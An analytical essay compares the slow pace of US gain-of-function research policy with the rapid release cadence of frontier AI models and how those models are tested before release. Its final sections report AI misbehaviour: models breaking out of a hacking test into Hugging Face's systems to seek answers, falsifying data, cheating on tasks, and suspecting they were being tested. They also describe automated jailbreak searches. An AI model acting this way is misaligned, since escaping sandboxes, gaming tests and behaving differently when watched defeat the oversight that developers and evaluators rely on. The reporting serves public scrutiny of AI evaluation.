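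HHS wanted advice on P3CO and on a separate set of rules for "dual use research of concern", legitimate life sciences research that someone could easily use to cause harm. COVID-19 disrupted the board's work before it started. The board reconvened in February 2022 with an updated charge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* (2023), and two working groups had a draft report ready in January 2023.

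The draft contained 13 recommendations. The board wanted clearer definitions, review of more kinds of pathogen, and fewer exclusions for surveillance and vaccine development. It also wanted someone to watch for enhanced pathogens throughout a project, since an experiment can produce one that nobody proposed to make. Finally, it asked for equivalent scrutiny of work the government funds abroad and for oversight of research the government doesn't fund.

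GAO published its own criticisms of P3CO in the same month. Both reports called for clearer criteria for referral, less secrecy, and some way to cover privately funded research. GAO had been raising the last issue since 2009, when it recommended that HHS choose a single body to assess the risk of leaving such research without oversight. The Congressional Research Service thought agencies could carry out many of the recommendations without waiting for Congress, though extending the rules to private laboratories might require new legal authority.

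OSTP released the new policy on May 6, 2024. It replaced P3CO and two policies on dual use research, and sorted the research they had covered into dual use research of concern (Category 1) and research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (Category 2). According to UC Riverside's *Institutional Review Entity (IRE)*, a pathogen now had to be likely to spread uncontrollably and cause "moderate to severe disease" or death to count as having pandemic potential. The U.S. Government also issued guidance with a section explaining "reasonably anticipated", a phrase that GAO had said nobody defined.

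In 2017, Carrie Wolinetz told NSABB that HHS was still considering a framework. Two months after the 2024 policy appeared, she described to the Senate how such rules are made. Wolinetz (2024) listed acts of Congress, several interagency committees, commissioned reports, advisory boards and public comment periods, and pointed out that officials had revised the system repeatedly over more than twenty years. Each step is easy to defend, but together they take years, even when everybody agrees on roughly what is wrong.

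| Phase | Dates | Time taken | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting to start, because of COVID-19 | Jan 2020 to Feb 2022 | 25 months | |
| NSABB's evaluation and draft report | Feb 2022 to Jan 2023 | 11 months | |
| Writing the 2024 policy | Jan 2023 to May 2024 | 16 months | |
| Preparing for it to take effect | May 2024 to May 2025 | 12 months | 12 months |
| Writing the 2026 policy | May 5, 2025 to July 28, 2026 | 449 days | 120 days |

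The pandemic explains only part of this delay. After the second charge in February 2022, the government still took 39 months to reach the date when new rules would apply, about as long as the whole funding pause of 2014 to 2017.

P3CO stayed in force throughout, however, so research continued between 2020 and 2025 under rules that officials' own auditors had found inadequate. During the earlier pause, officials had stopped the research while they worked out the rules. If agencies were failing to refer dangerous projects, as some critics believed, the slow revision left that problem uncorrected for five years and exposed the public to the risk, while scientists lost very little.

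### The order of May 2025

Universities spent the year of preparation trying to work out what the 2024 policy would require. COGR, an association of research institutions, reviewed the policy with the American Biological Safety Association and took questions to NIH and OSTP. Institutions especially wanted to see NIH's plans, because NIH funds most of the research the policy covers. Colorado State University told its scientists in *Institutional Review Entity (IRE)* that it was rewriting its procedures to match.

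On May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research". It directed OSTP to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and suspended federally funded research that might be dangerous gain-of-function research.

It is hard to tell how far anyone applied the 2024 policy. Two months after the order, the Congressional Research Service (2025) said it was unclear whether the policies that the 2024 policy was meant to replace still governed the research. Some universities used the 2024 policy anyway, and in April 2026 UC Riverside was still telling scientists to assess their work against Categories 1 and 2, notify the funding agency and draw up a plan for reducing the risks. No agency appears to have published a decision made under the policy. The 2026 policy replaces it and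 also names the oversight in the three documents that it had already superseded, apparently to avoid any doubt.

The suspension had clearer effects. NIH issued a first notice on May 7 and a second on June 18. The University of Maine told its researchers that, under the June notice, NIH would terminate support for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign entities in "countries of concern" or countries with inadequate oversight. NIH would suspend support for all other such research at least until the new policy was in operation. Scientists had to check their ongoing projects and report by June 30, which gave them 12 days.

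The new suspension went well beyond the 2014 pause, which was partly voluntary and limited to three groups of viruses. It applied to grants and even to collaborations that involved no NIH money. It covered any infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease, if the work would make it more harmful or transmissible.

The 120-day deadline passed on September 2, 2025, without a policy. More than eight weeks later, the Daily Caller News Foundation quoted Sean Kaufman, who runs a biosafety consultancy, complaining that nobody was treating the matter "with urgency". Bryce Nickels, a geneticist at Rutgers University, had read drafts of the policy as an NIH contractor before NIH let him go in August. He told Reason that the White House had no practical reason to miss its deadline.

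It missed the deadline by 329 days, during which AI developers released several new models. Kaufman and Nickels both wanted tighter rules, and they minded the delay even though the suspension was already in force, because the suspension was temporary and depended on laboratories to identify their own work as dangerous. They wanted a lasting ban and were beginning to doubt that they would get one.

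Officials have now tried three times to write a policy on enhanced pathogens after receiving expert advice or an order. They took 574 days after NSABB finished its report in 2016, about 16 months after its draft in 2023, and 449 days after the 2025 order. The third time, they did not have to wait for an advisory report and could work from the 2024 text. Skipping public consultation saved time at the start, but officials took about as long as before to do their own part. Agreement within the government seems harder to speed up than outside advice.

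### What the 2026 policy bans, and what it sends to review

P3CO did not prohibit any category of research. A proposal to enhance a dangerous virus could win approval if the benefits justified the risks, and two proposals did. The 2026 policy separates work that the government will never fund from work that it may fund after review.

| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
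| Research that could potentially turn out to be dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed if the new review body has examined it to make sure that it is not |
| Life sciences research in a country of concern, or abroad with a person or institution of concern | Prohibited |
| Other foreign research that could reasonably pose a threat, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after the agency has assessed the threat and the institution's ability to supervise the work |

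The seven outcomes that define dangerous gain-of-function research apply to any biological agent, whereas earlier policies relied more on lists of named agents. A footnote adds the creation of "mirror organisms", hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that living things use. To meet the definition, research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions or the loss of an agricultural export market.

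Purely computational work stays outside the ban unless it involves an entity of concern. A scientist may use software to design a more dangerous virus, but the policy applies to a proposal to make it. OSTP is to convene an interagency group to monitor developments in the use of AI in biology. The policy sets no date for the group's first meeting and gives it no power to stop anything.

The new body is called an "independent third-party review body", which overstates its independence. The funding agencies set it up, its members are officials and subject experts, and no rule sets how many must come from outside government. Inglesby and Lipsitch had wanted outsiders to be the majority. The policy does address some of their other complaints. The body must supply its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and publish an annual report on its recommendations, though it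 need not publish the risk assessments.

The policy also tries to fix the main weakness GAO had found in P3CO, which was that projects could escape review if nobody referred them. Scientists must now state in writing whether their proposals fall within the definitions, and a designated person at the university must certify each application. Each year the new body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a proposal falls outside the definitions. The scientist or the university can lose federal funding if such a statement is false.

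### Praise and complaints

Jay Bhattacharya, NIH's director, welcomed the first explicit federal prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) calls the policy a "paradigm shift" because he sees it as focused on risk and backed by real enforcement. Long-standing opponents of the research were also pleased. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, written for the campaign group Biosafety Now, Wain-Hobson interprets the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's on bird flu, as well as any revival of the 1918 flu virus.

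The American Society for Microbiology objected that the government had defined the categories so broadly that stopping the research in them would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should fund safer facilities and training instead. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff defended gain-of-function research in the Baltimore Sun as essential for detecting and treating potential pandemic diseases. Wain-Hobson replied in *Headwinds and harm* that they had confused ordinary gain-of-function research with the dangerous kind, and asked for one example of the dangerous kind producing a diagnostic test, a drug or a vaccine.

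That is a fair challenge, but it assumes that people can tell the two apart, and the policy is weakest on this point. Even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear that its vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

Kanta Subbarao's plan to adapt the MERS virus to mice would change the virus's host range, which is one of the seven outcomes, although NSABB's working group had not found this kind of experiment very worrying. Under the 2026 policy, the experiment could be banned, subject to review or free to proceed, depending on whether someone thinks a mouse-adapted virus could seriously harm society.

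The policy treats research as dangerous, and bans it, if it has a "substantial risk" of producing a listed outcome, but doesn't define that phrase. Research that "has the potential" to produce such an outcome needs review, which means that experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". A reviewer therefore has to decide when a non-trivial likelihood becomes a substantial risk, and a project's chance of funding depends on that decision. According to a footnote, benefits to medicine should be weighed against the possible harm, but it isn't clear whether a large enough benefit could exempt an experiment from the ban. This vagueness is disappointing after all the complaints about the phrase "reasonably anticipated".

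*A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a working paper from the research institute RAND, urges agencies to adopt defined, objective criteria, partly so that AI systems could help with the reviews. Clearer criteria would probably also speed up decisions, because reviewers would spend less time arguing over definitions.

### How long a decision is supposed to take

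P3CO had no deadlines. The 2026 policy has several, though not for every step.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Scientist and university complete the full risk-benefit assessment | None |
| Review body makes its recommendation | 90 calendar days from receiving the papers, "to the extent practicable" |
| Review body makes an expedited recommendation | 30 days, or less where national security requires it |
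| Funding agency decides | None |
| Scientist reports an unexpected dangerous result | 24 hours, after halting the work at once |
| University checks an approved project | At least once a year |
| OSTP reviews the policy itself | At least every 4 years |

During its 90-day review, the body can ask the university for more information, which the university should supply "in a timely manner". The policy doesn't specify whether the 90 days pause while the body waits. If they do, repeated requests could extend the review well past 90 days.

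The 30-day route is narrow. Only the head of an agency or a representative can request it, after consulting the director of OSTP and the president's national security adviser. The project must respond to a declared emergency or be critical to national security. Its potential benefits must also exceed its risks, which is strange because somebody has to judge this before the body has reviewed either.

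With the yearly checks, review continues after a project is approved. If the project's risks increase, the scientist should stop and notify the university and the agency, which then decide whether it needs further review. The four-year interval for revising the policy itself looks optimistic, because the revision that began in January 2020 took more than four years to produce a policy. At that speed, officials would still be working on one revision when the next was due.

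The body could be far busier than the P3CO group, because its definitions are wider and its audits alone might be a burden. If nearly all of the 1,000 or so grants that NIAID issued in 2013 had come with negative statements, a full audit would have meant reviewing about 250 files from one institute in a year. The audits are optional, though, so the body could do fewer of them when it is busy.

### Waiting for the new system

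The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the review body. One passage gave heads of departments 180 days to issue implementation guidance, while another gave funding agencies 120 days to issue it to research institutions. The two passages may refer to different documents, but the policy uses nearly the same words for both. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) mentions only the 120-day deadline.

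Readers don't agree on the starting date either. The policy is dated July 20 and counts its deadlines from "issuance", but the government released it on July 28. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, counts from the release. The review body was then due on October 26, 2026, and the guidance on November 25. If the count starts on July 20, they were due on October 18 and November 17, and the 180 days end on January 16, 2027.

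No agency appears to have announced the review body by the later of its two dates. The guidance was also still missing in late November from *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of rule changes for researchers. The list had the 2026 policy under future changes and described the flagged research as paused. Its newest entry was from November 16, the day before the guidance's earliest due date, so the list may have been out of date. NIH had by then issued guidance for another biosecurity policy, on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which suggests it could still produce such documents.

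Most scientists can ignore the wait, and UCLA (2026) told its researchers that they needed to take no immediate action. But flagged projects remain suspended until the guidance and the review body are both in place. By mid-November 2026, NIH's suspension had lasted about 17 months. Universities have 180 days to set up their own review committees and procedures, and they can't send a project that needs review to an agency until they have done so. If everyone used all the time allowed and the assessment took no time, a project submitted on January 16, 2027 would get its recommendation in mid-April, after a 90-day review. This would be almost two years after the order that suspended the work.

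The government overran its own 120-day limit for writing the policy by 329 days, which is a reason to doubt its other deadlines. But writing a policy is a different task from applying it. Many departments have to agree on wording that will bind them all, whereas a review body can make a recommendation on one project without deciding what should happen to the others. NSABB reviewed the two bird flu papers in five and a half weeks in 2011, with far less preparation than the new body should have. A recommendation within 90 days is therefore plausible, and 30 days may be possible in an emergency, but no project has yet gone through the new procedure.

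## How fast frontier models have followed one another

While officials spent 449 days replacing the 2024 policy on pathogen research, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, went from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 5. Opus 4 came out 17 days after the executive order of May 5, 2025, and Opus 5 came out four days before the new policy. Anthropic released eleven other models in between. But a company can call almost anything a new model, so the names alone don't show how much the models changed.

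### How long a model stays in front

The research institute Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released on March 14, 2023, led the index for 352 days. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and 16 other models had taken the lead by June 2026. Epoch AI puts the median lead of these 17 models at about seven weeks. The longest leads after GPT-4's were those of OpenAI's o1 (98 days) and o1-mini (96 days) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (84 days), which all began in 2024.

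Some changes of lead were close to ties. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that it had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. Epoch's count of the 17 leaders has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, while its September table has Fable 5 ahead by 0.8. Epoch recalculates the index as it adds tests, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven additions in July alone. The margin of error on either model's score is several points wide, but Epoch treats any increase as a new record. It says several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

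The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* interprets the data as a sign of fiercer competition, with jumps that come faster but are smaller than they were with GPT-4 or the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The jumps have shrunk since late 2024, when o1-mini and o1 each raised the record by more than six points. No later model in the September table raised it by more than 3.2 points, and GPT-5 Pro raised it by 0.3.

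The evidence for competition is weaker. The September table also lists 17 leaders after GPT-4, though not quite the same ones, and only nine of them took the lead from another company's model. The other eight were OpenAI models that replaced another OpenAI model. The seven-week figure therefore partly reflects how often OpenAI updates its products.

According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. This rate measures the pace of progress better than the number of records does, because a company can't change it much by splitting one improvement into several releases.

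### Anthropic's releases

Anthropic sells models called Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from smallest to largest. In June 2026 it added a more powerful line called Fable, which has a restricted version called Mythos.

| Date | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| May 22, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 143.0 and 142.3 |
| August 5, 2025 | Opus 4.1 | 144.4 |
| September 29, 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 |
| October 15, 2025 | Haiku 4.5 | 143.0 |
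| November 24, 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 150.0 |
| February 5, 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 155.0 |
| February 17, 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 | 152.2 |
| April 16, 2026 | Opus 4.7 | 155.9 |
| May 28, 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 157.7 |
| June 9, 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 162.5 (Fable 5) |
| June 30, 2026 | Sonnet 5 | 155.9 |
| July 24, 2026 | Opus 5 | 161.6 |
| September 1, 2026 | Fable 5.1 | |
| September 22, 2026 | Opus 5.5 | |
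| November 9, 2026 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | |

The scores and almost all the dates up to July 2026 come from Epoch's September table. The dates for later models come from 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (September 2026), Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) and Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). By November Anthropic was also offering Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

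The launches in the table are 38 days apart on average. New Opus models came out every 70 days on average, and only one of the seven gaps between them, from 4.1 to 4.5, was longer than 90 days.

OpenAI has moved at a similar speed. It began its GPT-6 series in September 2026 with Astra, and updated a cheaper model, Sol, to version 6.1 a few weeks later. It has since released version 6.2 of both, late enough that *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares Astra with Fable 5.2.

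### Pathogen delays on the AI calendar

The funding pause of 2014 to 2017 lasted 1,159 days. If it had started on the day OpenAI released GPT-4, it would have ended on May 16, 2026.

Epoch's September table lists 22 record-setting models from that period. Five of these set records only among models without reasoning, which the table tracks separately from reasoning models. The other 17 are GPT-4 and the 16 models that took the overall lead after it, as the top score rose from 126 to 162.

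METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March, a horizon of at least 16 hours, which is at least 270 times as long as GPT-4's.

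These figures are approximate. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Its January figures are therefore not strictly comparable with later ones, though the correction is small compared with the 270-fold increase. METR also regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. A model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half the time on tasks of that length, so it can't be relied on to complete two days' work.

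Measuring longer horizons will require harder tests. Epoch and METR have built one called MirrorCode, in which a model may spend weeks rebuilding a real program from scratch. By July 2026 the best model had scored 56%.

During the 449 days of the last policy rewrite, the record changed nine times and the top score rose from 147 to 162. GPT-5 came out three months into the rewrite with a time horizon of 214 minutes, according to METR's January figures. METR measured a time horizon more than four times as long, 16 hours, for Mythos Preview the following March.

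The 90-day review in the 2026 policy is nearly twice as long as a typical model holds the top score, though it is short compared with these delays. Of the 17 models that took the lead up to June 2026, only o1 and o1-mini kept it for 90 days. At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, the top score rises by about 3.5 points in 90 days, slightly more than the difference between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro.

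The change can also be measured by METR's horizon, which Epoch AI uses alongside its own index to study whether AI progress has sped up. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the horizon. At that ratio, models could handle tasks about 1.6 times as long by the end of a 90-day review. METR estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and at that pace the tasks would be twice as long. A reviewer's findings about a model would still hold after 90 days, but that model would often no longer be the most capable one available.

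| Pathogen interval | Period used for AI | Claude models released | Changes of overall record | New whole-number GPT models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,159-day funding pause | March 14, 2023 to May 16, 2026 | 19 | 16 | 1 (GPT-5) |
| 449-day policy rewrite | May 5, 2025 to July 28, 2026 | 13 | 9 | 1 (GPT-5) |
| One 90-day review | Average over the 449 days | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The counts in the table are calculated from Epoch's September data, assuming that AI developers kept working while officials deliberated. Many flu researchers couldn't do that during the funding pause. If a pause had stopped all frontier development for 1,159 days, GPT-4 might still have been the best model in May 2026.

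### What counts as a new model

The last column of the table, which counts only whole version numbers, gives a very different picture from the others. OpenAI took 877 days to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and then about 13 months to reach GPT-6. Anthropic took 383 days to get from Opus 4 to Fable 5. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*, a Turkish news report, treats versions 6, 6.1 and 6.2 as a single generation. If only generations matter, a 90-day review would fit comfortably between them, and the 449-day rewrite would be only slightly too long.

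But companies choose their own version numbers, and a lot can change between two whole-number versions. OpenAI's best score rose by nearly 12 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, more than half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Counting every named release, by contrast, overstates the pace at the frontier. Epoch's table lists 27 models released in the 90 days from May 16 to August 13, 2026, many of them small, cheap, or well behind the best. Five scored within five points of the record at the time, and only Fable 5 broke it. In the time allowed for one pathogen review, a review body would therefore have received 27 cases if it had to examine every release, and one if it examined only record-breakers.

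A review body that looked only at models that set a record score would have skipped Opus 5, which scored 0.9 points below Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5 as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks.

In principle, a reviewer could instead count base models, the models produced by the main training runs, since a developer can turn one base model into several products. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) confirms that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and so do Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Counting this way would shorten the table of Anthropic's releases somewhat, but it is hard to say by how much, because companies seldom disclose which of their models share a base. The computing power used in training might help outsiders guess, but Epoch's data lacks that figure for most leading models, and Epoch labels its estimate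 for GPT-5 "speculative".

Base models would be a poor unit for review because two products with the same base can carry different risks. Fable 5.2, for example, blocks high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology, and an older Opus model answers them instead. Mythos 5.2 has no such blocks, so Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has vetted. A reviewer would want to look at both products before deciding whether either could go on sale.

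An update that looks minor can also make a large difference on particular tasks. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger thezvi thinks most users will find Fable 5.2 no better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends it for long or difficult work. A team of 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents, copies of the model working together, took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. An earlier research version of Claude had taken 11 days.

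Anthropic's results on finding software vulnerabilities, a skill that can help both attackers and defenders, are less clear. Mediasat reports that Mythos 5.2 found 14.4% more vulnerabilities than Mythos 5.1 and 10.2% more than Opus 5.5 on one internal test, but was roughly level with Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's other tests. A reviewer couldn't have learned this from the ".2" in the name or from a general index. The same is true of GPT-6.2 Astra's results. OpenAI says it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. A lower price can also matter for safety, because it lets people with little money run a capable model for longer.

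### The months before release

A review that had to finish before a model went on sale would need to start well before the dates in the table. The time available would depend on how long the model existed before release, which varies.

OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, and released it 117 days later, according to Epoch AI. A 90-day review that started on the day of the announcement would have ended 27 days before the release. The result might have needed rechecking, though, because a developer can keep changing a model after announcing it.

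Opus 5 would have been much harder to review in time. Its training data ran to May 2026 and Anthropic released it on July 24, at most 84 days after the data ended. A 90-day review of the finished model would have delayed the release. Reviewers could have started earlier with a saved copy of the unfinished model, but Anthropic would still have been changing the model while they tested that copy.

People may already have been using a model for a while by the time it is released. Selected partners had Fable 5.2 before November 9, according to Denar's *Anthropic шокираше*, a report from North Macedonia. Denar also reports that the company Physical Superintelligence announced that day a proof in quantum computing theory that it had produced with an unreleased Anthropic model. Anthropic would not say whether the model was Fable 5.2.

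Developers also use new models to help build the next ones. Denar cites a METR report that found internal models were roughly doubling the speed of Anthropic's AI progress, though with a lot of uncertainty. If that is roughly right, a review that delays only public release would leave much of the pace unchanged, because the company could keep using the model to develop its successor.

### Companies can slow down

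Developers set the pace of releases and can change it. OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), which is why the company compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks that summer, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

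Fable 5 still led the index in the data that Epoch AI used on September 1, 84 days after its release. It had already held the lead longer than any model since o1. This may have nothing to do with the pauses, because Epoch's figures also include a lead that long from 2024, when nobody had paused.

The seven-week interval results from decisions by a few companies that watch each other closely, so a rule that applied to all of them could lengthen it and give reviews more time. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to its rivals, which is a much stronger reason to hurry than most virologists have.

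### Pathogen research also outruns its rules

A fair comparison should recognize that pathogen research also advances. The bird flu viruses existed before the government had a rule for identifying such projects, and the Boston University hybrid was not covered by a list that CDC had updated less than a year earlier.

Review has fallen behind in both fields, but a late decision is less useful in AI than in biology, where a question can stay relevant for a long time. Some of the studies held up by the funding pause were probably obsolete by its end, but NIH still considered two bird flu proposals from 2013 worth funding in 2019. Laboratory work is also slow, because researchers have to grow viruses, infect animals and wait for results, and a single grant usually pays for several years of it. If a decision on whether OpenAI could release GPT-4 took the same six years, it would arrive in 2029,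 when hardly anyone would still need it.

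## Testing frontier models before release

AI companies already review their frontier models before release, which takes weeks or months. A company tests its model against limits it has set for itself and lets selected outsiders test it too. It then decides whether the model is safe enough to sell, and publishes a summary of the evidence called a system card.

### The company's tests and the outsiders'

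OpenAI's limits come from its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. The framework sets two levels of concern, High and Critical, for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical weapons, and for AI self-improvement (a model's ability to do AI research). According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a goal. A model that reaches a higher level needs stronger safeguards, but the company may still release it.

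Testers switch some safeguards off to find out what a model can do, because a user might find a way around them. They also test with the safeguards on, using "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. Software does much of this work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one part of the automated search for jailbreaks took about 200,000 hours of chip time, or nearly 23 years on a single chip. A company with enough chips can therefore fit a lot of testing into a few weeks, whereas virologists can't speed up how quickly infected ferrets fall ill.

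The outsiders include METR and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In late 2024, AISI published pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's o1 and a Claude model, both done jointly with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute. In July 2026, the two bodies assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model with published weights. Companies also bring in specialists. For Astra, OpenAI used SecureBio for biology, Irregular for hacking, Apollo Research for deception and sabotage, and four private firms for jailbreaks.

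The public sees most of this evidence only after the company has made its decision. OpenAI published Astra's card on the day it began the release. Six days later it expanded the section on the limits of its behaviour tests, and on September 22 it corrected some health scores because the test had been set up wrongly. Some evidence stays private for good reason. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* leaves out technical details because some of the flaws Astra found may still be present in systems people use.

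### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's leadership decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient for release. For Astra, staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the leadership judged the safeguards sufficient. AISI tests models by voluntary agreement with the companies and cannot block a release. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the institute's role as evaluating models and bringing risks to light before they reach the public.

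Under P3CO, too, reviewers recommended and someone else decided. But the funding agency was deciding about other people's experiments, while OpenAI's leaders decide about their own product, which the company needs to sell.

The default during review also differs, in that a company's employees may be able to use the model while the public waits. OpenAI required Astra to pass new tests before staff could use it as a coding agent, and then restricted that use for a period. It also paused Astra work that did not meet its new security rules and let the rest continue.

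### How long outsiders get

People were already complaining about rushed testing in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to evaluate its newest models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, made a similar complaint in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). He said independent evaluators used to get about five weeks with a model before launch, but now get as little as five days. Canal sells evaluations, so he has an interest in longer ones, and "as little as" describes the worst case. But at least one documented window was shorter than five days.

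The table shows what evaluators and developers have disclosed about several recent tests. Chain of thought is the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Testers want to read it because it can show why a model did something, or whether it had guessed that it was being tested.

| Model | Evaluator | Timing | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI | Findings published two days after release | A pre-release copy |
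| GPT-5.5 | AISI | OpenAI changed the safeguards after AISI's tests | AISI could not verify the final safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Report published 13 days before the system card | Final model, a version without some safeguards, and chain of thought; OpenAI had to approve METR's text |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | Three days | Chain of thought for two of the three days |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Main findings in the system card; AISI's own post 25 days after release began | Chain of thought; follow-up experiments unfinished at release |
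| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | Report dated the day of release | Done in partnership with Anthropic |

The date for Opus 5.5 comes from the list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Publication dates show when evaluators finished, but not how long they had. OpenAI's card for Astra gives the length of Apollo's test, but not of those by AISI, SecureBio or Irregular. This makes it hard to compare AI reviews with the 90 days in the 2026 pathogen policy. P3CO reviews present the same problem, because nobody published how long any of them took.

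Astra rarely misbehaved in the simulations Apollo ran over three days. In one of them, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But in 41% and 51% of samples at the two highest reasoning settings, Astra's chain of thought showed that it suspected a test. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere. Given this awareness and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

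The dispute over GPT-5.5 was about its safeguards. OpenAI updated them after AISI's tests, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness and its own outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that this left the public to rely on "OpenAI's word". The objection is fair, because a configuration problem sounds like something engineers could fix, and a company that wanted AISI's answer before launch could have waited for it.

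METR had much better access to GPT-5.6 Sol. It received the final model, a version without some of its safeguards, the raw chain of thought, and OpenAI's updated answers to a risk questionnaire (METR, 2026). Because METR had seen sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before it was published. Readers can't know whether they asked for changes, but they can't have been very protective, since they let METR report that Sol had cheated more than any public model it had tested in the same way.

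### Astra's 27 days

On the night of August 6, 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day and began treating the model as if it had. It tightened security around the weights, isolated the test environments, and had software monitor everything Astra did as an agent, including during training. It also promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model.

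OpenAI had reason to be cautious because in July its models had broken out of a hacking test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to look for the test's answers. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI had paused some training, including some of Astra's, to make its systems more secure.

Staff then had to find out whether Astra was at the Critical level. It got a perfect score on an existing set of hacking tasks, but it may have learned about some of the flaws they tested during its training. So OpenAI assembled a new set of 20 flaws disclosed too recently for Astra to have seen. It also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, with experts supervising but not helping. Astra produced a working attack on each in less than two days.

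The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI chose the higher rating, though it could have cited the lack of a successful attack to argue for a lower one.

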